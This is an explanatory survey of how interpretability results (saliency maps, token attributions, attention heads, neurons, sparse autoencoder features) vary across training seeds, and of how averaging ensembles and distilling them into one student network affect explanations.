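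Averaging saliency maps over seeds removes the influence of the seed, but the architecture, the training settings and any bias in the dataset still affect the mean map. For example, a mean over 1,000 runs could be very stable and still highlight a hospital's label in the corner of each image.

An auditor who suspects that a deployed network relies on such a label wants instead to know what this particular classifier does, including its quirks. If the deployed system is one network, averaging its map with those of other runs would hide the evidence. If the system is an ensemble, the auditor needs the mean map over only its members.

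Ye and Farnia similarly argue that debugging a misclassification requires fidelity to the network, while discovering a phenomenon requires maps that stay stable when the training changes. They prove that adding more noise in SmoothGrad tightens a bound on instability but loosens a bound on how far the smoothed map can be from the original gradient. In their ImageNet experiment, smoothing raised the number of shared pixels among the top 500 from about 57 to 109.

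SmoothGrad takes less compute than training more networks, but it averages over altered copies of the image rather than over training runs. If one run relies on a dog's head and another on its body, smoothing each map will not make either one show both. Its benefits also vary. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared maps from two network designs and found that SmoothGrad maps differed the most between them and GradCAM maps the least.

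### Chest X-rays

In a study of chest X-rays, Watson and colleagues (2022) tested whether a computer could tell which run a map came from. The paper is *Agree to Disagree: When Deep Learning Models With Identical Architectures Produce Distinct Explanations*. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a pretrained image network, to detect fluid in the lungs, using a set of 77,483 X-rays, and repeated the training with different seeds. For each pair of runs, they trained a simple linear classifier to identify which of the two had produced a given map. If its accuracy is M, then

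consistency = 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|

averaged over the pairs. A score of 1 means that the classifier can only guess, and a score of 0 means that it is always right. The SHAP maps scored 0.33, so the classifier identified the right run about 83% of the time. Maps from integrated gradients scored 0.17.

The SHAP maps differed both in the lungs and heart, which matter for the diagnosis, and in the background. Watson and colleagues suspect that each run learned different spurious cues as well as different relevant ones.

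However, the consistency score is very sensitive to small differences. If one run's maps were identical to another's except for a faint mark in the same corner of each, the classifier could separate the two sets perfectly and consistency would be 0, although a doctor would see no difference. A score of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that only a third of each explanation carries over to another run.

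Watson and colleagues contrast the networks with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose training problem is convex. The support vector machines scored 0.94, though on handwritten digits rather than X-rays. No single neural network scored above 0.07 on the digits, so the contrast is sharper when the task is the same.

They also tested an ensemble of three DenseNets that voted on each X-ray. It was more accurate than single networks, at about 81% compared with 76%, but its consistency was almost the same, at 0.34. Three members are too few to remove much noise, and this test is sensitive enough to detect the noise that remains.

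### A faithful map of the wrong thing

"Noise" may be an unfair name for these differences, since a map that varies between training runs may still describe each run accurately. Plain gradients do so by definition. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) supports this point with experiments that replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The network's gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned, but its guided backpropagation maps did not.

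Woerl and colleagues accept this, and say that their results do not show that any of the methods is bad. Watson and colleagues go further and argue that if the explanations are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the networks. They have limited evidence that the explanations are faithful. Two standard measures of explanation quality were only weakly correlated with consistency, which shows that inconsistent maps are not simply poor ones but doesn't prove that they are faithful.

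Even exact gradients can exaggerate how differently two networks behave. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image, and Black and colleagues proved that two classifiers can give the same answer to every input while their gradients are unrelated. An analyst would have to cover parts of a golf ball and compare the outputs to find out whether two runs rely on different parts.

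The objection is a good defence of saliency maps as explanations of single networks, but it does not help someone who has inspected one member and wants to explain the ensemble. A map that describes the peculiarities of one training run more faithfully will resemble the ensemble's mean map less.

### When the mean blends different strategies

The mean of the members' saliency maps may describe a strategy that no member uses. If half the members recognise a dog by its head and the other half by its body, the mean map highlights both, each at half strength. This map still describes the ensemble correctly, because a change to the head alters half of the members' logits and therefore the average.

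If half the members of an ensemble use only the head and the other half only the body, the mean map can be the same as if every member used both. The two ensembles could still behave differently when something hides the head, because half the members of the first would lose their only cue while every member of the second could still use the body. The map of standard deviations distinguishes the two cases, since it is large over the head and body only when the members disagree. An analyst who publishes a mean map should therefore publish the standard deviations with it.

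Woerl and colleagues think that real runs differ partly in this way. They looked through the maps from many runs in sequence, and the networks seemed to focus on different features of the same object. The maps also had varying amounts of background noise.

Blending is a more serious problem when the members have different designs. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) predicted how authentic AI-generated images would seem to people. They froze the weights of six pretrained networks and trained ten small prediction modules on top of each. Within a design, GradCAM maps from different runs had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. These maps were much more stable than those of networks trained from scratch, but the ten runs shared almost all their weights. Across designs, maps made by masking parts of the image were nearly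 uncorrelated, except those of two closely related VGG networks.

The average of all 60 models predicted people's authenticity ratings better than any single design, with a correlation of 0.73 against at most 0.64. But the two VGG designs predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the ratings that quality explains, the correlation between the VGG predictions and what remained was close to zero. The ensemble's map therefore mixes regions that look authentic with regions that are just sharp and well rendered, and the map alone doesn't distinguish between them.

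Some maps can even cancel when averaged across networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each one separately. A popular technique applies the network's final classification step to every patch to produce a map that supposedly shows where the network detects the class. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) measured how often the object's patches scored higher than the background. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, a standard classifier, but in only 6.4% for a network of the same design trained with a different optimisation method. The second network also classified accurately, but its maps were usually inverted.

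In small artificial tasks, Schaffer and colleagues found that changing only the seed could switch a network's maps from normal to inverted. They also proved that a simple transformer can produce exactly the same logits with either kind of map. If an ensemble contained one network with each kind, their average patch map could be nearly blank, even though both networks and the ensemble compute the same function. Gradient maps cannot cancel in this way because they depend only on the function a network computes, whereas patch maps depend on its internal representations.

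## Language models trained from different seeds

An input attribution for a text assigns a number to each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of each pixel. Developers often build text classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on labelled examples. Runs that start from the same pretrained model share nearly all their starting weights, so one might expect their explanations to agree better than those of image classifiers trained from scratch.

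### Two hundred copies of a news classifier

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights, to distinguish news reports from opinion pieces. They trained it 200 times on the same 8,000 articles from a Belgian broadcaster. The random seed determined the starting weights of a small classification module, the order of the articles and the units that dropout disabled.

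The 200 models scored between 93.1% and 96.6% on 1,000 test articles. A weaker model's explanations might differ just because it is weaker, so Bogaert and colleagues looked for groups of models that the test set could not separate. If a and b are the highest and lowest accuracy in a group, p is their mean and n is the number of test articles, they calculated

z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/n)

and treated the models as equivalent if z was below 1.96. For all 200 models, z is about 5. For the 100 models with the closest scores, which ranged from 95.0% to 95.7%, it is about 1. A larger test set would detect smaller differences and leave fewer models in the group. They then kept only texts to which every model gave the same label, so that neither accuracy nor the prediction gave any reason to prefer one model's explanation.

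The attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the model's output backwards through the layers, giving each input token a share. On two news texts of about 50 tokens each, the correlation between different models' attributions was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Using only the 100 most accurate models made little difference (0.15 and 0.42). Two texts are too few to establish a typical value, but they show that agreement depends on the text.

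When classifying a report about a parliamentary motion, two of the models gave most weight to punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions. A third, trained with another seed, gave most weight to nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three correctly labelled the text as news. The third map alone would suggest that the classifier relies on mentions of political actors, while either of the others would suggest that it relies on sentence structure.

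By the estimate used for credit classifiers, correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 between runs imply correlations of about 0.39 and 0.63 between one run and the mean of very many runs. The mean map here is only a summary of the members, because relevance propagation follows a network's internal structure and is not guaranteed to obey the linearity rule that makes averaged attributions exact.

The recurring part of the explanations contained useful information. Bogaert and colleagues listed the words that ranked among the top hundred in at least five of ten models. The list for news included days of the week and verbs of quotation, and the one for opinion included words such as "disaster" and "of course". They turned these patterns into nine new features for a logistic regression, whose training always reaches the same solution. Its accuracy on articles from a different newspaper rose from 76.8%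 to 80.6%. The lists also contained words such as "parking", which probably reflect quirks of this collection of articles that comparing seeds cannot filter out.

### Tasks and classes with stable explanations

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, repeated the procedure on other tasks, using CamemBERT for French and the similar RoBERTa for English. They again trained 200 models per task and selected equivalent models and unanimous texts. They measured stability as the correlation between one model's attributions and the mean attributions of all the others, averaged over the models, which is close to what someone analyzing an ensemble needs to know.

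In the easiest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the model had to identify which. All the selected models reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly, assigning nearly all the relevance to the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered the agreement slightly.

Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that one class contained "John" and the other contained neither name. The models were still perfectly accurate, but agreement for the class without a name fell to about 0.7. Relevance propagation can score only words that are in the text, so it could not score the absence of "John", which decided the label. Each run instead spread its relevance over irrelevant words somewhat differently. Averaging the runs would produce a stable map, but it would still not show why the models chose that label.

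The stability of explanations differed most between two real tasks. Explanations were more stable for abstracts from astrophysics and number theory, which models classified with 99.8% accuracy, than for news and opinion articles, where accuracy was about 96%. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies. That is plausible and fits the "John" experiment, although the texts also differed in length and language. An analyst with only one run can therefore have more confidence in its explanation if a few obvious words determine the label.

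### The same attention head in another place

Fine-tuned copies of a model inherit its internal parts. To find out whether those parts would also have formed from different random starting weights, researchers need models pretrained separately from such weights. Sets of these models are rare because pretraining is expensive, but they exist for some small models, including versions of GPT-2 and the Pythia family.

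In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for one simple part in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. An attention head is a part of a transformer that decides, for each token, how much information to take from each earlier token. A "1-back" head takes it mostly from the token immediately before. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j in a text of n tokens, the head's 1-back score is

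R = 1/(n − 1) · Σ A(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n

Trott distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond, and tested two of them.

| Kind of correspondence | What the two parts share | Finding for 1-back heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What they do for the model | Not tested |
| Developmental | When they form in training | Very consistent |
| Positional | Where they are in the model | Only partly consistent |
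| Relational | Which other parts they work with | Not tested |
| Configurational | Their region or shape in weight space | Not tested |

In all four sizes, 1-back attention rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but in the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Even within a layer, a head's number is arbitrary, like the order of hidden units.

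Every member of an ensemble should therefore have a head that attends to the previous token (a 1-back head), but its layer may differ between members. The head's position makes no difference to the averaged output, but it matters to an analyst who wants to test the head's role by switching it off. Disabling the same numbered head in every member would remove a 1-back head from some and an unrelated head from others. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so even a head that recurs in every seed may contribute differently to each model's predictions.

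Previous-token attention is about the simplest thing a head can do, and Trott chose it partly for that reason. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in 26 designs of small GPT-like models. They trained 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each with twelve. Their stability score for a head works as follows:

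1. Run 100 prompts through two copies and record every head's table of attention between tokens.
2. Compare the head's tables with those of each head in the same layer of the other copy, using cosine similarity, and average over the prompts.
3. Keep the best match, and average the result over all the other copies.

In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Across the designs, the middle layers were the least stable, and the drop was larger in models with more layers and for longer prompts. Even unrelated heads would score well above 0, because the score takes the best of several candidates and heads with different functions can have similar attention tables. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a head's behaviour carries over.

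In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to influence the output more than the other heads in their layer, so an analyst cannot dismiss them as unimportant. But Bali and colleagues found that heads became more stable with weight decay, the same kind of penalty on large weights that brings the toy model's two runs closer together. They also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, was much more stable than the heads.

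### How many neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked the same question about neurons, the hidden units in a language model's feed-forward layers. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity had the highest correlation with it.

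Among tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will always correlate fairly well by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model. They then subtracted the best correlation from this second search. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four other models, was more than 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million weights and 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

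Many of the universal neurons had clear roles. Some responded to a particular word, and others to a word's first letter, medical text, or a preceding comma. One lowered the probability that the next token is a year. A neuron with a close counterpart in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, so an analyst who finds a match in a second run has some reason to expect it throughout an ensemble.

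The percentages depend on the cut-off of 0.5, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge has no principled basis. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five small GPT-2 models in pairs. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons were universal at a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. The share at 0.5 had risen from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next.

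Nandan and colleagues also switched neurons off. Switching off the universal ones changed the predictions considerably, while switching off all the others supposedly changed them very little. If that were right, a model would still work with about 94% of its neurons deleted. This result is surprising enough to need independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

Even when few neurons recur across models, the models may compute the same things. One model could represent a concept with a single neuron and another could represent it with a combination of twenty. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to provide a better unit, but their training also depends on a random seed.

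### The seed of the explaining tool

As described earlier, a sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features. If h is the activity at one layer, z is the list of feature activations and ĥ is the rebuilt activity, then

z = σ(E·h + b), ĥ = D·z + c

Here σ sets most entries to 0. The common TopK version keeps only the k largest. Each feature has a reading direction (a row of E) and a writing direction (a column of D). Training starts from random values of E and D, so two autoencoders can produce different features for the same model.

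Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features differ. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activity in the same order, changing only the seed, and paired the features one to one, as in the matching of hidden units described earlier. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by reading directions and by writing directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 30% of features were shared on one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and 42% were shared on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000.

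Training more autoencoders continued to produce new features. With nine of them trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. An analyst using a different seed would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be read as the list of features the model really uses.

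Autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, which makes it harder to compare models. Suppose an analyst trains one autoencoder on each of two Pythia runs and finds that 40% of the features match. The two models could differ a great deal, or they could be identical and only the autoencoders differ. To find out, the analyst would need to train several autoencoders on each model and check whether features match better between two autoencoders from the same model than between two from different models.

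The distinction also affects how an analyst should spend a limited budget on explaining an ensemble. Suppose the analyst wants one number, such as the total effect on the output of all features to do with gender. Let the number vary between members with variance σ² and between autoencoders on the same member with variance τ². If the analyst trains t autoencoders on each of m inspected members out of K, and the variations are independent, the earlier formula for the variance of the error gains a second term:

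σ²(1/m − 1/K) + τ²/(m·t)

Suppose an ensemble has ten members, σ² and τ² both equal 1, and there is enough computing time to train ten autoencoders. Training all ten on one member gives an error variance of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while training one on each member gives 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Both approaches reduce the noise from the autoencoders to 0.1, but only the second also removes the error due to differences between members.

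### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more reassuring results on the effect of the autoencoder's seed. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and recorded how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

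On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary, compared with the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Dictionary size probably explains part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a looser test, comparing only the writing directions.

To test whether the unstable features matter, they removed randomly chosen features and measured how well the autoencoder could rebuild the model's activity and how well the model could predict the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44%). Even so, removing stable features did far more damage. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable features more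 often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

These are averages over ordinary text, so a feature active on two tokens in a thousand can determine the output on those tokens and still barely change the average. An analyst looking for a rare behaviour therefore can't assume that the features most autoencoders miss are harmless.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different autoencoders span similar spaces, even when the individual features don't match. For example, if part of a model's activity varies within a plane, one autoencoder might describe it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with two diagonal directions. Neither of the first autoencoder's features matches one of the second's, but both pairs cover the same plane. When the researchers took the main directions along which one autoencoder's unstable features vary, those directions captured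 other autoencoders' unstable features almost as well as they captured the first one's.

In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues built activity from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 nearly every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The shared region is much larger in GPT-2, where the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available directions by their measure of dimension. Knowing that two dictionaries share that region therefore reveals less about their unstable features than the artificial test suggests, and the researchers do not claim that the region explains every unstable feature.

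The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. In an older type that penalises total activation, instead of keeping only the k largest activations as TopK does, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the autoencoder rebuilt the model's activity less accurately. More training lowered the unstable share in the TopK version to about 8% and then stopped helping. Features with good descriptions were not always stable. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features whose automatic descriptions scored well, but few of those features reappeared with another seed.

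Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed the model's activity about as well. Although this dictionary combines several autoencoders, it still describes only one model.

### One vocabulary for several models

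To describe an ensemble with features, an analyst needs a way to tell when two members share a feature. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that separately trained dictionaries have no built-in correspondence between their features.

The simplest remedy is to translate between the models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine Pythia models, each with 70 million weights and trained from a different seed. An autoencoder trained on one model's activity reconstructed another model's activity less accurately than a constant guess would have. McCann then fitted a single rotation to align the two models' activity on one batch of text. After this rotation, the same autoencoder worked almost as well on the second model as on the one it was trained on.

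If this holds up, much of the apparent difference between seeds is just a different choice of axes. But McCann also reports that 98% of features had a fairly similar writing direction in the other seed before any rotation. A random rotation should scramble those directions too, so this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rotation is random. The work has a single author and covers small models, so it needs replication. A rotation also preserves all distances and angles, so it cannot represent something that one model has learned and the other has not.

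A crosscoder handles that case by training one dictionary on several models at once. For two members, A and B, it works like this:

1. Give both models the same text and record their activity, h_A and h_B, at the same token.
2. Compute one list of feature activations from both: z = σ(E_A·h_A + E_B·h_B + b).
3. Rebuild each model's activity from that list with its own writing directions, D_A and D_B.
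4. Adjust all the directions to reduce the two rebuilding errors, plus a penalty on each feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two writing directions.

Each feature thus has one activation but two writing directions, one for A and one for B. If both directions have substantial length, the feature is shared, even if the directions are completely different. If the direction for B has shrunk to almost zero length, the feature is private to A.

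The penalty can make a shared feature look private. Suppose a feature always has an activation of 1, and its true writing directions have length 1 in A and 0.05 in B. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of length, minimizing the loss shortens each direction by 0.05, to 0.95 in A and 0 in B. An analyst would classify the feature as private to A although B has a weak version of it, so features that look private need checking in the other model.

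A universal sparse autoencoder has the same aim but a different training procedure. At each step, it takes the activity of one randomly chosen model as input and reconstructs the activity of all of them. This favours features that can be read from any of the models. A feature that exists only in model A can help only when A is the input, so training favours it less, and more of what is peculiar to one model may end up in the reconstruction error.

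With either method, "shared" means that the features are correlated on the text used for training. In the toy model with two equal inputs, run A uses x1 and run B uses x2, but a crosscoder needs only one feature, their common value, to represent both. It would therefore learn no features private to either run, which would suggest that the runs agree completely, even though they disagree whenever the inputs differ. On the input (1, −1), for example, A's value is 1 and B's is −1, and no single activation of the shared feature fits both.

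### Does the shared dictionary describe the average?

A crosscoder's training target is the activity inside each member, and the averaged output never enters into it. The analyst has to connect the two. This is easiest at the last layer, where a token's logit is roughly a weighted sum of the activity. If member m reads the logit along the direction u_m, feature i adds

zᵢ · (1/K) · Σ u_m · D_{m,i}, with m running over the K members

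to the averaged logit, where D_{m,i} is the feature's writing direction in member m. The rest of the averaged logit comes from constants and from whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild.

A shared feature's contributions can cancel in the average, as input attributions with opposite signs do. Private features can matter more than they seem to. Suppose that in each of ten members, the shared features add 3 to the logit of the right token and the private ones add 2. Each member's private features add only 0.2 to the average, so an analyst might drop them as negligible. But the private features of all ten members together add 2 of the 5, so a description limited to the shared features would miss 40% of the averaged logit.

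The private contributions could also differ in direction between members. If they were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, their average over ten members would have a standard deviation of about 0.63, and the shared features would explain most of the result. To find out which case applies, an analyst can remove the private features, recompute the averaged prediction and compare it with the original.

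The sum above does not work in earlier layers, because the later layers transform the activity non-linearly. The analyst instead has to remove a feature from each member, run each member to the end and average the outputs. This is also necessary at the last layer if the ensemble averages probabilities instead of logits.

As with saliency maps, whether to keep the private features depends on whether the analyst is studying a general phenomenon or one particular system. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat each seed's details as noise to average over. Those researchers could leave the private features out of a shared dictionary, but a company that has to explain the predictions of ten particular networks must keep them.

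## Distilling an ensemble into one network

A company that has to explain the average of ten networks could avoid most of the work by replacing them with one. The usual method is distillation, which trains a single network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the ensemble (the teacher). Developers mostly use distillation to save computation, since an ensemble of ten takes about ten times as long to run as one member.

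If the company deploys the student and retires the ensemble, an explanation of the student describes the system in use. If it keeps the ensemble and inspects the student as a stand-in, the explanation applies to the ensemble only to the extent that the student matches it.

Ordinary training gives a network one correct label for each example, such as "car". In distillation, a student network instead learns to match the ensemble's probabilities, called soft labels, such as 90% "car" and 10% "cat". It's not obvious why soft labels should help, because the single label is already correct.

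### Several cues for one class

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain it by the structure of the data, which they call multi-view. Most images of a class contain several cues, and any one of them is enough to recognise the class. A car has wheels, headlights and windows, but a photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels. Their theory describes training on such data as follows:

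1. Early in training, a network learns one cue for each class. Which one depends on its random starting weights.
2. That cue is enough to classify most of the training images. Once the network classifies an image by a wide margin, the image has almost no further effect on the weights.
3. The images that lack the learned cue are too few to teach the network another one. It memorises them by their noise and so gets every training image right.
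4. On new images that lack the learned cue, the network fails.
5. Other runs learn other cues, so the ensemble covers more of them than any member.

Their example has two classes with two cues each, such as cars with wheels and headlights, and cats with eyes and ears. In 80% of images, both cues of the right class appear at strength 1. In another 10%, only the first cue appears, and in the last 10%, only the second. Every image also contains one cue from the other class at strength 0.1. For instance, a car's headlights may look slightly like a cat's eyes.

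Run A's network learns to recognize wheels and eyes, while run B's learns headlights and ears. For simplicity, we assume that each network's score for a class equals the strength of the cue it has learned for that class.

| Image | Run A (car, cat) | Run B (car, cat) | Average (car, cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with both cues, trace of eyes | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.05 |
| Car with headlights only, trace of eyes | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.05 |
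| Car with wheels only, trace of ears | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.05 |

Run A misclassifies the second car as a cat, and run B does the same with the third. The average classifies all three correctly. If the trace in the second image were of ears instead, run A would score both classes 0 and could not choose between them. Allen-Zhu and Li also count such cases as errors, so each run has a test accuracy of 90%.

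If each run is equally likely to learn either cue, all K members of an ensemble learn the same cue for a given class with probability 1/2^(K−1). That is 50% for two members, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Adding members beyond ten should hardly help. According to a Microsoft Research article about the theory, ensembles of 100 networks are typically no better than ensembles of ten.

Now suppose a student is trained on the average's outputs. Its score for "car" is a · wheels + b · headlights, and training has to find a and b. Setting a = 1 and b = 0, as in run A, fits the true labels but not the soft labels. A cat image with a trace of wheels has an average car score of 0.05, so the student needs 0.1 · a = 0.05, which gives a = 0.5. Cat images with a trace of headlights give b = 0.5 in the same way. The student therefore gives each cue half weight, as the average does.

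Attribution assigns all the credit to the wheels for run A, but splits it equally between wheels and headlights for both the ensemble and the student. In this example, an analyst can therefore explain the ensemble correctly by inspecting the student, but not by inspecting a single member.

### From the example to real classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks with many classes and two cues per class. Let μ be the share of images in which one of the two cues is missing or very faint. With high probability, a single network's test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, because in about half of those images the cue it learned is the missing or faint one. The ensemble and the student each have a test error of at most 0.001μ.

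They also cover self-distillation, in which the teacher is a single network of the same design. A student network that keeps its own cues and adds its teacher's has both cues for about half the classes and one for the rest. Its error should therefore be about 0.25μ, and their bound is 0.26μ.

To test the theory, they trained ten copies each of several image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they measured these accuracies:

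| | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Distilled student | Share of the ensemble's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% | 40% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 79.03% | 56% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.81% | 72% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. On the easier CIFAR-10, the ResNet-28-10 student (97.22%) did as well as its ensemble (97.20%).

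To test whether networks can manage with a fraction of the available cues, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained new networks on only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. For one design, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the ensemble's fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. That fits the idea that each member misses some cues and the ensemble collects them. Averaging generally brought no clear gain on artificial data without several cues per class.

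An ensemble of distilled students does better than a single student, which should not happen if every student learns all the cues. On CIFAR-100, ten ResNet-34 students averaged 73.57% accuracy, and their ensemble scored 75.60%. Allen-Zhu and Li correctly stress that ensembles of students don't do much better than ensembles of ordinary networks. But students still gain two points from ensembling, compared with about five for ordinary networks, so they are more alike than ordinary networks but not identical. An explanation of one student therefore still depends partly on its training seed.

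### Models that cannot pass on what they know

Distillation requires a student that can learn new features. Allen-Zhu and Li show this with kernel models, in this case simplified networks whose features stay fixed at random starting values. Training adjusts only each feature's weight. On CIFAR-10, the best of ten such models scored 66.68% and their ensemble scored 70.54%. A student distilled from the ensemble scored 66.01%, so the whole gain was lost.

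Each kernel model has its own random features, so averaging ten models pools ten sets. The student has only one set, and training it on soft labels cannot add the others. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of the ten kernel models as a single model, it scored 72.86%, even better than the ensemble. By contrast, ten ResNet-34 networks trained jointly as one sum scored 68.88% on CIFAR-100, lower than a single network. The benefit of a ResNet ensemble must therefore come from training the members separately rather than from the number of networks.

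### Accurate students that disagree with their teacher

A student network can match the accuracy of its teacher ensemble without giving the same answers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish accuracy from fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the teacher. They measure fidelity mainly as the share of test images on which both choose the same class.

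Their students minimise the standard distillation loss,

loss = −τ² · Σ pⱼ · log qⱼ

where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities after dividing all logits by a number τ, called the temperature. A higher temperature makes small probabilities more visible. With logits of 4 and 0, the second class gets 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and 27% at a temperature of 4. In the example with cars and cats, the traces that taught the student its missing cue are small signals of this kind.

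Distillation is usually described as training a student network to match its teacher, and on an easy task the student did match closely. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, and a student of the same design agreed with it on more than 99% of test images once the student had seen enough examples. On CIFAR-100, where teacher and student were both ResNet-56s, agreement stayed below 80% even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images.

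They then distilled an ensemble of five and tried many ways of altering the training images to give the student more to learn from. The best student agreed with the ensemble on 86% of test images, compared with 84.5% using ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. For about one test image in seven, an explanation of the best student would therefore account for a different label from the ensemble's. An analyst can find these cases by running both systems, but only if someone has kept the ensemble.

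The student learned less from its teacher than the 86% suggests, because any two accurate classifiers agree on many images. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues compared each student with one taught by a different, independently trained teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did.

A student's accuracy is a poor guide to its fidelity to the teacher, and in self-distillation the two can conflict. With few extra images, the ResNet-56 student was more accurate than its teacher, so the two must have differed. As fidelity rose, the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's. With an ensemble of three as the teacher, fidelity and accuracy rose together, but only slightly. In contrast, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teacher also gained more from self-distillation,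 although fidelity always fell short of 100% there too.

### Why the match stays imperfect

Agreement was low even when student and teacher had the same design, and larger students hardly improved it, so the student's size isn't the main cause. The cause could be the distillation data, if they don't determine what the student should do on other inputs. The toy model with two equal inputs is an extreme case. Its ensemble computes x1 + x2, which gives the right answers on the training data. A student that starts from weights of (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), as run A did, and learns nothing about how the ensemble treats unequal inputs. Adding one such input to the distillation data, for example (1, −1) with the ensemble's output of 0, would bring the student to (1, 1).

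Stanton and colleagues split CIFAR-100 in half and trained the teachers on one half. Students distilled on the other half matched their teachers somewhat better than students distilled on the teachers' own training images. Students distilled on both halves matched best, but their agreement with the teachers still reached only about 85%.

The larger problem was that students failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. Agreement could fall to about 60% when those images were heavily altered. In a simpler test with ResNet-20, agreement was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000, although a student with the teacher's own weights would have matched it perfectly.

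Stanton and colleagues then started students from mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, training ended in a different region of weight space and the student disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

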